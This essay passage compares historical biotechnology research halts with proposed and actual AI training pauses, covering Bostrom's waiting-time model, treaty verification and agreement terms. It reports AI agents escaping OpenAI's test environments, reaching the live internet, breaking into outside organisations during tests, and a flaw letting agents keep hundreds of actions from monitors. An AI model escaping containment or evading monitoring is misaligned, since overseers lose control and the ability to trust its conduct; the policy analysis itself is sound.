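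But "permanent" may be too strong for an executive policy, since a later president could withdraw it. The fetal tissue halt was in effect a ban for three years after November 1989, until a new president, Clinton, ended it in a day. Seger records that NIH announced key changes to its fetal tissue policy on 22 January 2026, exactly 33 years after the halt ended. Policies of this kind have tended to change after elections, which makes a permanent ban less likely but also means researchers cannot rely on permission.

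The other cases show little evidence of Bostrom's "not today" mechanism, in which officials repeatedly set a date for ending a halt and then balk at ending it. Sullivan extended the fetal tissue halt indefinitely in a single decision. The closest match is again the 2025 suspension, where officials missed one deadline and then set several more.

The cases agree better with Bostrom's view of which halts are most likely to last. He expects a government moratorium to outlast a leading developer's voluntary pause, and he expects a halt to be more likely to become permanent when a political movement has stigmatised the technology. Scientists imposed two of the halts on themselves, and most of the work resumed within seven months in one case and about a year in the other. Most of the government halts lasted longer, and the ones that hardened concerned cloning, abortion and, after COVID-19, pathogen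 research, all of which had determined political opponents. However, scientists may have volunteered to stop only where they expected to restart soon, in which case their halts would have been short whoever had run them.

Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced international prohibition is the kind of halt most likely to become permanent, because the work could not continue in any country. None of the ten halts was of this kind, so they cannot test the most serious version of his worry.

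In the recombinant DNA case, by contrast, the halt soon ended for most of the work, but the Guidelines that replaced it are still in force after 50 years. They are now so loose that few researchers would call them a ban, and NIH has drafted a replacement policy meant to remove more "red tape for low-risk research".

### What ten chosen cases can support

Ten cases are enough to show that temporary halts do not always become bans, since several ended and the work resumed. But no one can safely assume that a halt will end when its sponsors say it will.

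The ten halts are far too few to give a rate. If they were a random sample, two bans out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. Only three of the halts had a length of their own, and none of those ended just because its date arrived. Even if 63 per cent of such halts ended that way, a random sample of three would have a 5 per cent chance of including none that did. The overrun ratios are no better for forecasting, since multiplying a promised length by four would mean relying on a handful of mostly American decisions.

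The cases are also not independent. Three concern fetal research, three concern dangerous pathogens and two concern recombinant DNA, so the ten halts come from only five controversies. The 2025 suspension happened partly because critics thought the rules that ended the 2014 pause were too weak.

The halts in the table are also not a random sample, because historians and lawyers write about halts that caused trouble. A funder that stopped some grants for two months, fixed a problem and restarted on time would have left little record beyond a few letters. If there were many such halts, the table exaggerates how often halts overrun. But it could understate how often they become permanent, because people may remember a moratorium that turned smoothly into a ban only as a ban. A search for "moratoria" would then miss the cases that Bostrom fears.

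The table leaves out calls for a halt that everyone ignored, such as Lanphier's 2015 request that laboratories stop editing human embryos and the open letter from Science for the People at Asilomar. These calls produced no halt whose length could be measured, so leaving them out does not distort the figures on duration. However, the table cannot be used to judge how often calls for a pause succeed, because it includes only the successful ones.

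## Whether the biotechnology cases are evidence about AI

Some advocates of an AI pause treat halts like these ten as evidence that AI developers could also stop for a time. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Researchers and governments have paused risky work.
2. The pauses held.
3. The pauses made the work safer.
4. AI resembles biotechnology in the respects that made this possible.
5. Therefore an agreed pause in AI development could hold and make AI safer.

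The 1974 halt is enough to refute the claim that competing researchers never stop together. But predicting that an AI pause would work requires all four premises, and the fourth is the hardest to defend.

### Who uses the precedent

The best-known appeal to past pauses is in an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published in March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wrote that society had paused other technologies, including human cloning, germline modification and gain-of-function research. These examples are weaker than they sound because cloning laws are mostly bans, governments never agreed to halt germline modification, and the gain-of-function pause restricted one government's grants.

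*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. The paper cites the Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibit some of their own research, especially when they are unsure they can contain a new threat. That is a fair reading, since the participants did defer a short list of experiments. But the treaty would have states forbid broad categories of research, possibly for decades. The paper does not rely heavily on Asilomar, because nearly all its other precedents are arms-control treaties and laws on nuclear secrets, which come with inspectors or penalties.

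Abiri (2025), a law professor, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* against the view that countries must drop AI safety rules to win a race. Some researchers say they can learn to make advanced AI safe only by working with the most advanced systems, so strict rules would hold safety research back. Abiri replies that in 1974 and 1975 biologists halted their work, assessed the risks and devised graded containment, and that decades of research followed with no documented public health incident.

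The reply is only partly right. If the danger was negligible, a clean record is weak evidence that the controls worked. The recombinant DNA rules did hold back safety research by slowing the polyoma experiment, so Abiri's opponents could cite the same history.

Other writers have been less careful with the facts. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) credits the Asilomar conference with calling for the moratorium, but the conference ended it. The paper also describes the measures as effective and the moratorium as universally observed. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research, cites Asilomar and the bird flu dispute to show that scientists can restrict the spread of dangerous knowledge. But the Asilomar rules restricted experiments, not publication, and the journals printed both bird flu papers in full. The paper argues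 more convincingly that AI makes the problem harder, because people can easily copy algorithms and data once they exist.

Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out that the Asilomar biologists worked in universities that collaborated, while most AI developers work for private companies that compete. It favours "speed bumps" over a complete pause.

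*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) quotes the judgement that "self-interest, not altruism, was most evident at Asilomar", because scientists who made no sacrifice would have invited strict outside regulation. The paper compares these scientists with technology companies that treat moral questions as technical ones to keep their authority. If that is right, it weakens Asilomar's reputation more than the argument for a pause, because AI companies might also stop out of self-interest if they feared something worse from legislators. But the precedent then depends on a credible threat of regulation, which biologists faced and which AI companies in the United States face less clearly.

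### The first three premises

The first premise is true of narrow activities. The 1974 letter covered two types of experiment, and the 2014 pause stopped about 20 projects. Nobody has paused the main work of a whole field, which is what the 2023 letter asked the leading AI companies to do. A closer AI counterpart to the 1974 letter would ask developers to postpone particular experiments, such as training agents with internet access, while the rest of their work continued.

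The second premise, that researchers complied, holds for the voluntary halts of 1974 and 2012 as far as anyone knows, although nobody inspected the laboratories. The 2014 pause held for federally funded research because the government controlled the funding. But He Jiankui defied a broad consensus against heritable human genome editing.

The third premise is the weakest, because the recombinant DNA halt and the gain-of-function pause each probably added little safety. Even if AI were exactly like biotechnology, these cases would suggest that a halt itself would add only a little safety.

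A moratorium that reduced risk only slightly where the danger was negligible might reduce it more where the danger is serious. If advanced AI is as dangerous as some advocates believe, there is more risk to remove. But that risk may also be harder to remove, as Grace argued the biological risk would have been if it had been real.

### Recombinant DNA in 1974 and AI in 2026

In 2015, Grace compared AI with recombinant DNA on features that make attempts to prepare for AI look unpromising. She judged the risks of AI about as hard to assess as those of recombinant DNA but more novel, since the latter resembled familiar infections. She also found that respected scientists working on recombinant DNA in 1974 were more concerned than their counterparts in AI, and noted that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk.

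Grace's point about leadership no longer holds. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. But the signatories of the 1974 letter asked colleagues to join them in giving up experiments, while the AI executives answer to investors and had not yet agreed to stop anything together.

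The table compares the features that helped the 1974 halt to hold and to end safely.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | A small academic field whose leaders signed the letter | A few large rival companies, mainly in the United States and China |
| Money at stake | Little as yet, though Stanford applied for a patent during the halt | Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it went public |
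| Main funder | NIH, which paid for most of the American work | Private investors and customers |
| The hazard | Two types of experiment, which a scientist could recognise in advance | Abilities that developers cannot fully predict before training |
| Restart | Four levels of containment, with weakened organisms | Isolated computers and network limits, with no equivalent of a weakened organism |
| Visibility of a breach | Scientists had to publish to get credit | Large data centres are hard to hide, but research on algorithms is easy to hide |

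Biologists competed for discoveries, but those who waited seven months lost little. AI developers expect a lead to matter more, and they compete across borders. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next competitor did.

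Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that pauses alone would soon lose its lead. But he also reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment, so China is willing to slow its own companies.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to test the common claim that each state would do best by breaking a mutual halt. It finds that under certain conditions a halt is in a state's own interest. A simpler model than the paper's shows what such conditions involve. Suppose both states have halted and one considers resuming. Success would bring it a benefit *B*, but with probability *p* it would lose control of the system and suffer a loss *L*. Resuming pays only if

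(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, which means *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If a disaster would cause a loss nine times as large as the benefit of success, a state that puts the risk above 10 per cent should keep to the halt even without monitoring. The calculation changes if it suspects that the other state is secretly building the system, because holding back would no longer protect it from a disaster and the rival would gain any benefit. Two states that fear the technology could still race if neither trusts the other to stop.

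NIH could back up the 1974 halt because it funded the work and had an interest in its reputation. No public body is in that position in AI. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. According to the article, competition produced some of the leaps in the technology, and the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China.

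A biologist could tell from the 1974 moratorium letter whether it covered a given experiment. For AI, Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much computing power a training run needs to produce particularly dangerous abilities, so any limit on computing power is a guess. The gain-of-function dispute is a closer match here, because its reviewers also had to rely on what scientists could reasonably expect an experiment to produce.

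Graded containment let the Asilomar participants resume work whose hazards they could not measure. AI developers can copy part of this by training on isolated computers and restricting network access, but they have no good equivalent of biological containment. Curtiss could cripple a bacterium without spoiling the experiment because the scientists cared about the added DNA. Developers train an AI system to make it more capable, so weakening it defeats the purpose. AI agents in OpenAI's tests also searched for flaws in their enclosures and found some, whereas bacteria do not look for a way out of the laboratory.

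Scientists who broke the 1974 moratorium would have exposed themselves by publishing their results. AI companies can profit from a system without explaining it, and OpenAI withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition and safety. But a large training run leaves physical traces that a biology laboratory does not. Scher and colleagues think governments can locate data centres with about 10,000 advanced chips, and that very large ones are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Below 100 chips, they expect detection to become quite difficult. Abiri is more pessimistic, because development takes place inside commercial clouds and anyone can copy a finished system. These views partly concern different things, since inspectors may be able to detect a giant training run but not a copied model or a researcher with a better algorithm.

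The biotechnology cases that most resemble AI on these features are also the ones where restraint worked worst. Private fertility clinics and Fouchier's laboratory continued with other funding, and He Jiankui worked in secret. Heritable editing since 2018 is a counterexample, because start-ups have money and a motive, yet nobody is known to have repeated what He Jiankui did. Laws in about 70 countries and the American bar on FDA review probably explain this more than scientists' voluntary restraint does.

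### Bostrom's list of ways a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists several dangers besides permanence, and the biotechnology record bears on most of them.

He worries that a pause may come too early, leading people to think it pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. The recombinant DNA halt is a test of this worry, because the danger turned out to be tiny and Watson came to regret signing the letter. But influenza researchers borrowed the idea for their own pause in 2012, and Baltimore and Berg asked for restraint over genome editing in 2015. One apparently needless halt did not stop biologists from pausing again, though some had grown wary of the word "moratorium".

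Bostrom sees another drawback to an early halt, because he expects safety research to go fastest once people have the actual dangerous system to study. Biologists likewise built their weakened bacteria and tested for infection after they had the technique, and mostly after the halt.

Work can also move elsewhere during a halt. This happened whenever the halt depended on one funder, as with the fertility clinics and Fouchier's laboratory. The 1974 halt avoided this by appealing to scientists everywhere, and none of its histories mentions a laboratory moving abroad. A pause in AI development looks more like the funding cases unless the main countries join.

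Bostrom's third concern is "safety theater", rules that add paperwork without reducing danger. P3CO comes close to this because it covered so few projects, though its reviewers did refuse some of the work they reviewed. The numerical standard for weakened bacteria is a more worrying precedent, because the strains passed an official test and still survived better in people than their designers had expected. An AI system could similarly pass a test that does not capture how it behaves elsewhere.

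The worst case of cheating in biology was by a state. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, the year of Asilomar, but kept running a secret weapons programme that used recombinant DNA methods. Other governments could not send inspectors because the convention did not provide for any. An AI treaty that relied on declarations could fail in the same way, which is one reason Scher and colleagues put so much effort into monitoring chips.

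Biotechnology offers little guidance on the risk that hardware and algorithms keep improving during an AI pause, causing a sudden jump in progress when it ends. Editing tools did improve while people refrained from heritable editing, but base editing made the postponed step less dangerous. In AI, better hardware and algorithms would make the first system built after a pause more powerful.

The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump in AI training could be when it ends. Abiri cites an estimate that the cost of training one early language model fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, or by a factor of about 3.2 a year. If costs kept falling at that rate, a developer with a fixed budget could train a system with about 1.8 times as much effective computing after a six-month pause, and about 40 times as much after a pause as long as the 38-month gain-of-function pause. This is a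 rough calculation, and the true rate may have changed. A treaty could remove the jump by restricting research on chips and algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, but the pause would then have to stop a much wider range of work.

Bostrom also fears that a national security exemption could push AI into military programmes. The 2014 notice contained such an exemption, but the known exceptions went to influenza and MERS research at NIH. This is mildly reassuring, though officials would have had reasons to keep a military project secret.

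### The six-month pause that nobody observed

The 2023 letter is the clearest test of an open appeal to AI developers. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu, but no major laboratory stopped. According to Harvard International Review, development instead appeared to speed up, and Musk founded his own AI company within months.

The committee behind the 1974 letter, led by Berg, included the inventors of the technique, who promised to stop their own experiments. Most people who signed the 2023 letter on AI had no large training run to give up, and the leading companies had not promised to pause. The closer biological comparison is Lanphier's 2015 call for a moratorium, which also had little effect on laboratories.

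Bostrom warns that if people call for a pause, nobody complies and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to those who gave the warning. That doesn't seem to have happened. Three and a half years after the letter, several of the companies that had ignored it were calling for a slowdown themselves.

### The company pauses of 2026

Companies did begin to pause in 2026, each on its own.

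| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An unreleased model escaped its test environment | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks for training aimed at release; until 28 August for its largest planned run | OpenAI's own decision |
| Anthropic, August | Came after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision |
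| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training of its most capable models, and much of their internal use | 11 days, to 1 October | Tests, repairs and tighter network limits |
| Anthropic, November | A wish for stronger safeguards, with no incident | The first stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Continuing in early December |

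*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the August pause and a shift of OpenAI's resources towards safety. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) gives the date when OpenAI restarted its largest run. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) described Anthropic's first pause.

The September pause is the best documented. OpenAI set no date for resuming but said it would do so when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI also said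 it found no route that agents could trivially use without its monitors detecting them.

OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network security and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

OpenAI's pause does better than the biotechnology halts on the three checks for safety gained. OpenAI did protective work while training was stopped, the repairs were in place when it resumed, and the risk was real, since a model had already got out. The 1974 halt did not include such protective work, and the risk turned out not to be real. But OpenAI could have run the same tests without stopping, and most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed its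 internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

In each case, the company that wanted to continue also decided when it was safe to continue. The influenza researchers were in the same position in January 2013, and their critics objected to this at the time.

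Anthropic's second pause differs from the others because no accident prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to security and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the pause if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued, which he acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time.

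This is some evidence that a company with a lot of money at stake can hold back voluntarily. Six weeks is a small sacrifice, though. At the rate Abiri estimates, the effective computing a given budget buys would grow by only about 14 per cent in that time. The delay is therefore little evidence of whether the same company would wait a year while a rival trained a stronger system. Amodei himself said that only a law could ensure that everyone complied.

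As of early December 2026, no companies or governments appear to have agreed on a joint pause. The closest to a common commitment is the White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the steps the companies accepted on 3 December, none of which requires them to stop any training. They are to hire an outside auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the year, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

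## What terms an agreed AI delay would need

Each company that paused AI training in 2026 set its own terms and could end its pause whenever it chose. Companies or governments that wanted to pause together would have to agree on terms beforehand, even though they disagree about how valuable a delay would be. A bounded pause appeals as a compromise because it has a known end and gives time to make the technology safer.

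### Why the two views want different endings

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, which is about 31 million in six months. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing if people manage to control it. If he is right, a six-month pause would deny many of those people a much longer life. Someone who takes this person-affecting view can accept a pause that makes the launch safer, but needs to know when it will end, because every month of overrun adds to the deaths.

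A longtermist also counts the people who might live in the far future. *Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Haggstrom, quotes Bostrom's own 2013 estimate that lowering existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. That comes to at least 100 million lives, about three times the number of people who die in six months. On these figures, almost any real cut in extinction risk justifies waiting, but a pause that ends before the risk has fallen achieves nothing.

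Longtermists want the end of a pause to depend on safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt until the field has "justified confidence" that it can continue without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher say that reaching this confidence might take decades.

Even a longtermist has a reason not to delay AI indefinitely, since a war or an engineered pandemic could wreck civilisation in the meantime. Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in safety equals the yearly risk from other causes.

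### A model of how long to wait

Bostrom (2026) asks how long existing people should want to wait for superintelligence, and leaves future generations for later work. His simplest model assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live without it and 1,400 years with it. The first figure is roughly life expectancy at birth minus the median age of the world's population. The second is how long people would live on average if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country.

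If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 per cent. A 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years of life.

Waiting adds a third option. The model assumes a constant yearly chance of death of 1 in 40, so the share of people who survive a wait of *T* years is exp(−*T*/40). Average life expectancy is then:

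- launch now: (1 − risk before) × 1,400
- launch after *T* years: 40 × (1 − exp(−*T*/40)) + exp(−*T*/40) × (1 − risk after) × 1,400

The first part of the second line is the time people live through while they wait. For a short pause it is roughly *T* years, which is tiny beside 1,400. If we drop it, the 1,400 cancels out, and waiting helps existing people only if

(1 − risk after) / (1 − risk before) > exp(*T*/40).

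Suppose the risk starts at 10 per cent, which Scher and colleagues say is the chance many experts give that AI causes human extinction. The table applies the test to three six-month pauses: one that ends on time, one that overruns as much as the White House's 2025 policy did, and one that overruns as much as the influenza researchers' 60-day pause did.

| Actual length | Risk must fall from 10 per cent to | Cut needed |
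|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.9 per cent | 1.1 points |
| 22 months (3.7 times as long) | 5.7 per cent | 4.3 points |
| 37 months (6.15 times as long) | 2.8 per cent | 7.2 points |

The full formula gives 1.1, 4.1 and 7.0 points, so the shortcut introduces little error. Under this formula, a pause longer than about 4.3 years cannot help existing people, even if it removes the risk completely.

To cut the risk by 1.1 points in six months, safety researchers would have to reduce it by about 21 per cent a year, twice the rate Bostrom calls "moderate". Keeping up that pace for 22 months would cut the risk by about 3.5 points, which is too little to justify the overrun, so a pause that is just worthwhile at its stated length stops being worthwhile when it overruns.

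### Objections to the model

The model exaggerates the harm of a short pause. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent, but the real rate is about 0.76 per cent, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are far from old age. With the real rate, the three required cuts in the table fall to about 0.3, 1.3 and 2.1 points. The required cut still grows with the overrun, but a six-month pause becomes much easier to justify.

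Readers who commented on Bostrom's paper questioned its assumptions about the benefits of superintelligence. He assumes that everyone gets the longer life, though the treatments might go mainly to the rich. He also gives little weight to the chance that ordinary medicine will lengthen lives without superintelligence, which would reduce the loss from waiting. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but notes that it has been slow. He also admits that he picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", though the choice has little effect here because the number cancels out of the approximate test.

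Haggstrom objects that the model leaves out most of what people want. Many care about their descendants and humanity's survival, and few would knowingly accept a high risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out, since old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while young people want an earlier one for their parents. This answers the objection about living relatives but not about future generations.

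One reader tested how concern for future generations would change the result. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in the model is eight months. If people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for later generations, it becomes 11 years, and the risk at the end of the wait is about 6 per cent instead of 19. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, so the sacrifice is modest on the model's assumptions.

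Bostrom's analysis shows negotiators how much safety work a pause must produce to justify its length, though he writes that it does not on its own support any particular policy. His model assumes that the risk falls steadily while people wait. Several biotechnology halts produced little protective work, so the terms of an agreement have to ensure that the risk does fall steadily during an AI pause.

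### A narrow definition of what stops

Biologists could tell which experiments the 1974 letter covered, whereas the broader 2014 notice needed exemptions within about two months. With a narrow definition of what is paused, people also give up less during the delay, because they can keep using existing AI systems in medicine and elsewhere.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses computing power to define which AI training runs must stop. It forbids runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, so the treaty would forbid another run of that size.

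A computing limit weakens over time because developers keep improving their algorithms, so a system trained just below the limit next year will be more capable than one trained there today. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would rather set the threshold by what a system can do, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language account of his November essay. But developers cannot fully predict a system's abilities before they train it, so a threshold based on abilities may take effect too late. A computing limit is probably good enough for a six-month pause, because algorithms can improve only a limited amount in that time. A pause lasting decades would have to lower the limit repeatedly, which the draft treaty allows.

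### A funded programme of work

Most of the safety work on recombinant DNA came after the 1974 halt, and the main study of gain-of-function risks began only after funding for that research had stopped. An AI agreement should therefore list the protective tasks, specify who will do and pay for each one, and start as many as possible before anyone stops training.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies write that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress deliberately, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Barnett and Scher call the ability to slow progress an "Off Switch" and argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want to build it, because it would also help against terrorism and other dangers.

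Anthropic's latest pause shows what a programme might include. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. But the article gives no measurable test for when that work is done.

A harder objection concerns timing. Bostrom thinks safety research goes fastest once the dangerous system exists. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to that point and then pause before full deployment.

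This plan only works if developers can keep a dangerous system contained while they study it, and OpenAI's models got out of their test environments in 2026. A programme could deal with this by having developers stop briefly now to repair their containment and save the longer stop for when the more capable system exists.

### A body that decides when to resume

The influenza researchers and the AI companies decided for themselves when to resume. Rivals who stop together would need an outside body to decide this, if only because none of them would trust another's judgement about its own work.

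The fetal research cases show that such a body can run out of money before it decides, and that officials can ignore its advice. An agreement should fund the body until its last decision and state whether officials may overrule it.

Scher and colleagues would give the decision to an executive council that begins with the United States and China and stays small so that it can act quickly. Companies would find it hard to set up such a body without governments. According to UA.News, an agreement among competitors to slow down may count as a cartel under the law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.

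Companies might also gain control of the body overseeing the delay. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. His argument applies better to writing the rules than to judging whether a system is safe, which needs technical experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned.

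Others want the decision to rest on wider consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on it until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The 2019 genome editing proposal had a similar condition, "social consensus", which nobody defined. A deciding body could hold public hearings and publish its reasons, but if it had to wait for the world's consent, the pause would probably become a ban in practice.

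### What happens if the deadline passes

A pause that expires unless renewed, like California's cloning ban, gives people who fear resumption a reason to finish the safety work. A pause that continues by default, like the US funding halts of 2014 and 2025, puts the pressure on developers, who cannot end it themselves. However, the only precedent that supports automatic expiry is California's ban, which was an easy case.

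A lapse might also let developers resume with nothing ready. An agreement could allow one extension of a fixed length if the deciding body votes for it and gives reasons. It could also set an outer limit that nobody can extend. If a six-month pause had an outer limit of one year, the worst case in the worked example would require a cut of about 2.3 points, instead of 4.3 or 7.2.

Amodei has proposed something similar for new models. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors, and a regulator could extend this period considerably. UA.News does not mention a limit on the extension. Without one, the regulator could prolong the wait indefinitely.

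### A graded restart

An AI agreement that copied Asilomar's graded containment would let safer work restart first, without waiting for every problem to be solved.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed a version of this. UA.News reports that they would cap how far a superintelligence's abilities may exceed people's and raise the cap in steps. Before each step, a company would have to show that it has safeguards for the next level of risk, starting with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. They suggest measuring ability by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

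Graded levels can also be wrong, as with the disabled bacteria, and AI tests may be even less precise. In his model of safety testing, Bostrom assumes that tests can identify a terrible system but usually cannot tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Asilomar's levels were rough guesses, but scientists could revise them because a mistake at a low level would probably have caused only a few infections. An AI restart needs the same margin for error, so the first level should allow only systems whose failure people could survive and correct.

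### Verification of rivals

An agreement to delay AI development would need inspections, because a company can profit from secret work. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections when the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

Bostrom, though wary of pauses, describes one that the United States and China might agree on if their AI projects were about equally advanced. Both would suspend large training runs for a finite period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest data centres were idle. Scher and colleagues propose much stricter terms, which would allow no group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and would also interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

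Scher and colleagues admit that their system could leak secrets and create some openings for authoritarian control. A short pause could use a less strict system, because a company that hid a small group of chips would gain little in six months. It might gain a great deal over decades, so a long halt needs the stricter system. But even light inspection takes time to set up, and a six-month pause could end before the inspectors were ready, so governments would have to agree on access and train the inspectors before the pause began.

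### Which terms each side would resist

The two views lead people to resist different terms.

| Term | Likely resistance on a person-affecting view | Likely resistance on a longtermist view |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | Little, since useful work continues | Developers may reach the same danger by a route it does not cover |
| Funded programme | Little, if it starts before the halt | Little, unless finishing the tasks counts as proof of safety |
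| Deciding body | It may never approve a restart | Companies or governments may control it |
| Lapse at the deadline | Little | Strong, since the danger may be unchanged |
| Graded restart | The higher levels may never open | Even the first level may be too dangerous |
| Verification | It takes time and needs intrusive powers | Little, though many would want it stricter |

Negotiators could probably agree on the funded programme first, because it makes a short pause more useful and reduces the need for a long one. The lapse would be the hardest term to agree on.

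### Where a date conflicts with a safety condition

If an agreement has both a date and a safety condition, the two views conflict only when the date arrives before the condition is met. If the condition is met first, both favour resuming early, and a pause with only a date would waste the remaining time.

Even then, a person-affecting view does not always favour resuming. The deaths during the first six months have already happened, so the choice depends on whether another six months would reduce the risk enough to justify the further deaths in that time. Bostrom finds that a policy that responds to test results does better than any fixed delay, because it allows an early launch when tests go well and a longer wait when they go badly. He adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

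In Bostrom's model, the delay ends on schedule if safety improves as forecast. With a risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best choice is to wait eight months and then launch. A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that the model would give the same delay every time someone ran it, so the launch would never come. This could happen if the forecast is too hopeful. If the risk has not fallen after eight months and everyone still expects it to fall by a tenth a year, the best choice in the model is to wait another eight months, and the delay could be extended repeatedly in this way.

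The overruns in biotechnology make that a realistic worry. An agreement could guard against it by granting extensions only for progress the programme has already made.

The condition for ending the delay is also hard to write. A cut in risk of 1.1 percentage points is far too small for the tests in Bostrom's model to detect, so negotiators could not sensibly write "the risk must fall to 8.9 per cent" into an agreement. They could instead list tasks, such as repairing known flaws and having outsiders try to break the containment. Anyone can check whether a task is finished, but finishing it may not make the system much safer, as with the P3CO review that ended the 2014 pause.

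If the risk is still 10 per cent at the outer limit and likely to fall only slowly, the person-affecting model favours launching, while a longtermist would wait. No wording can satisfy both views, so the negotiators have to choose between them in advance. A longtermist might accept the limit because the alternative could be no agreement. A person-affecting negotiator might accept a later limit in return for a narrow definition of what is paused and an early restart of safer work.

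Part of this dispute is about facts. In Bostrom's simplest model, a starting risk of 10 per cent can justify a wait of at most 4.3 years, while a starting risk of 50 per cent can justify up to about 29 years if the wait removes nearly all the risk. Two negotiators who both care only about people alive today could therefore disagree by decades about the maximum wait because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.
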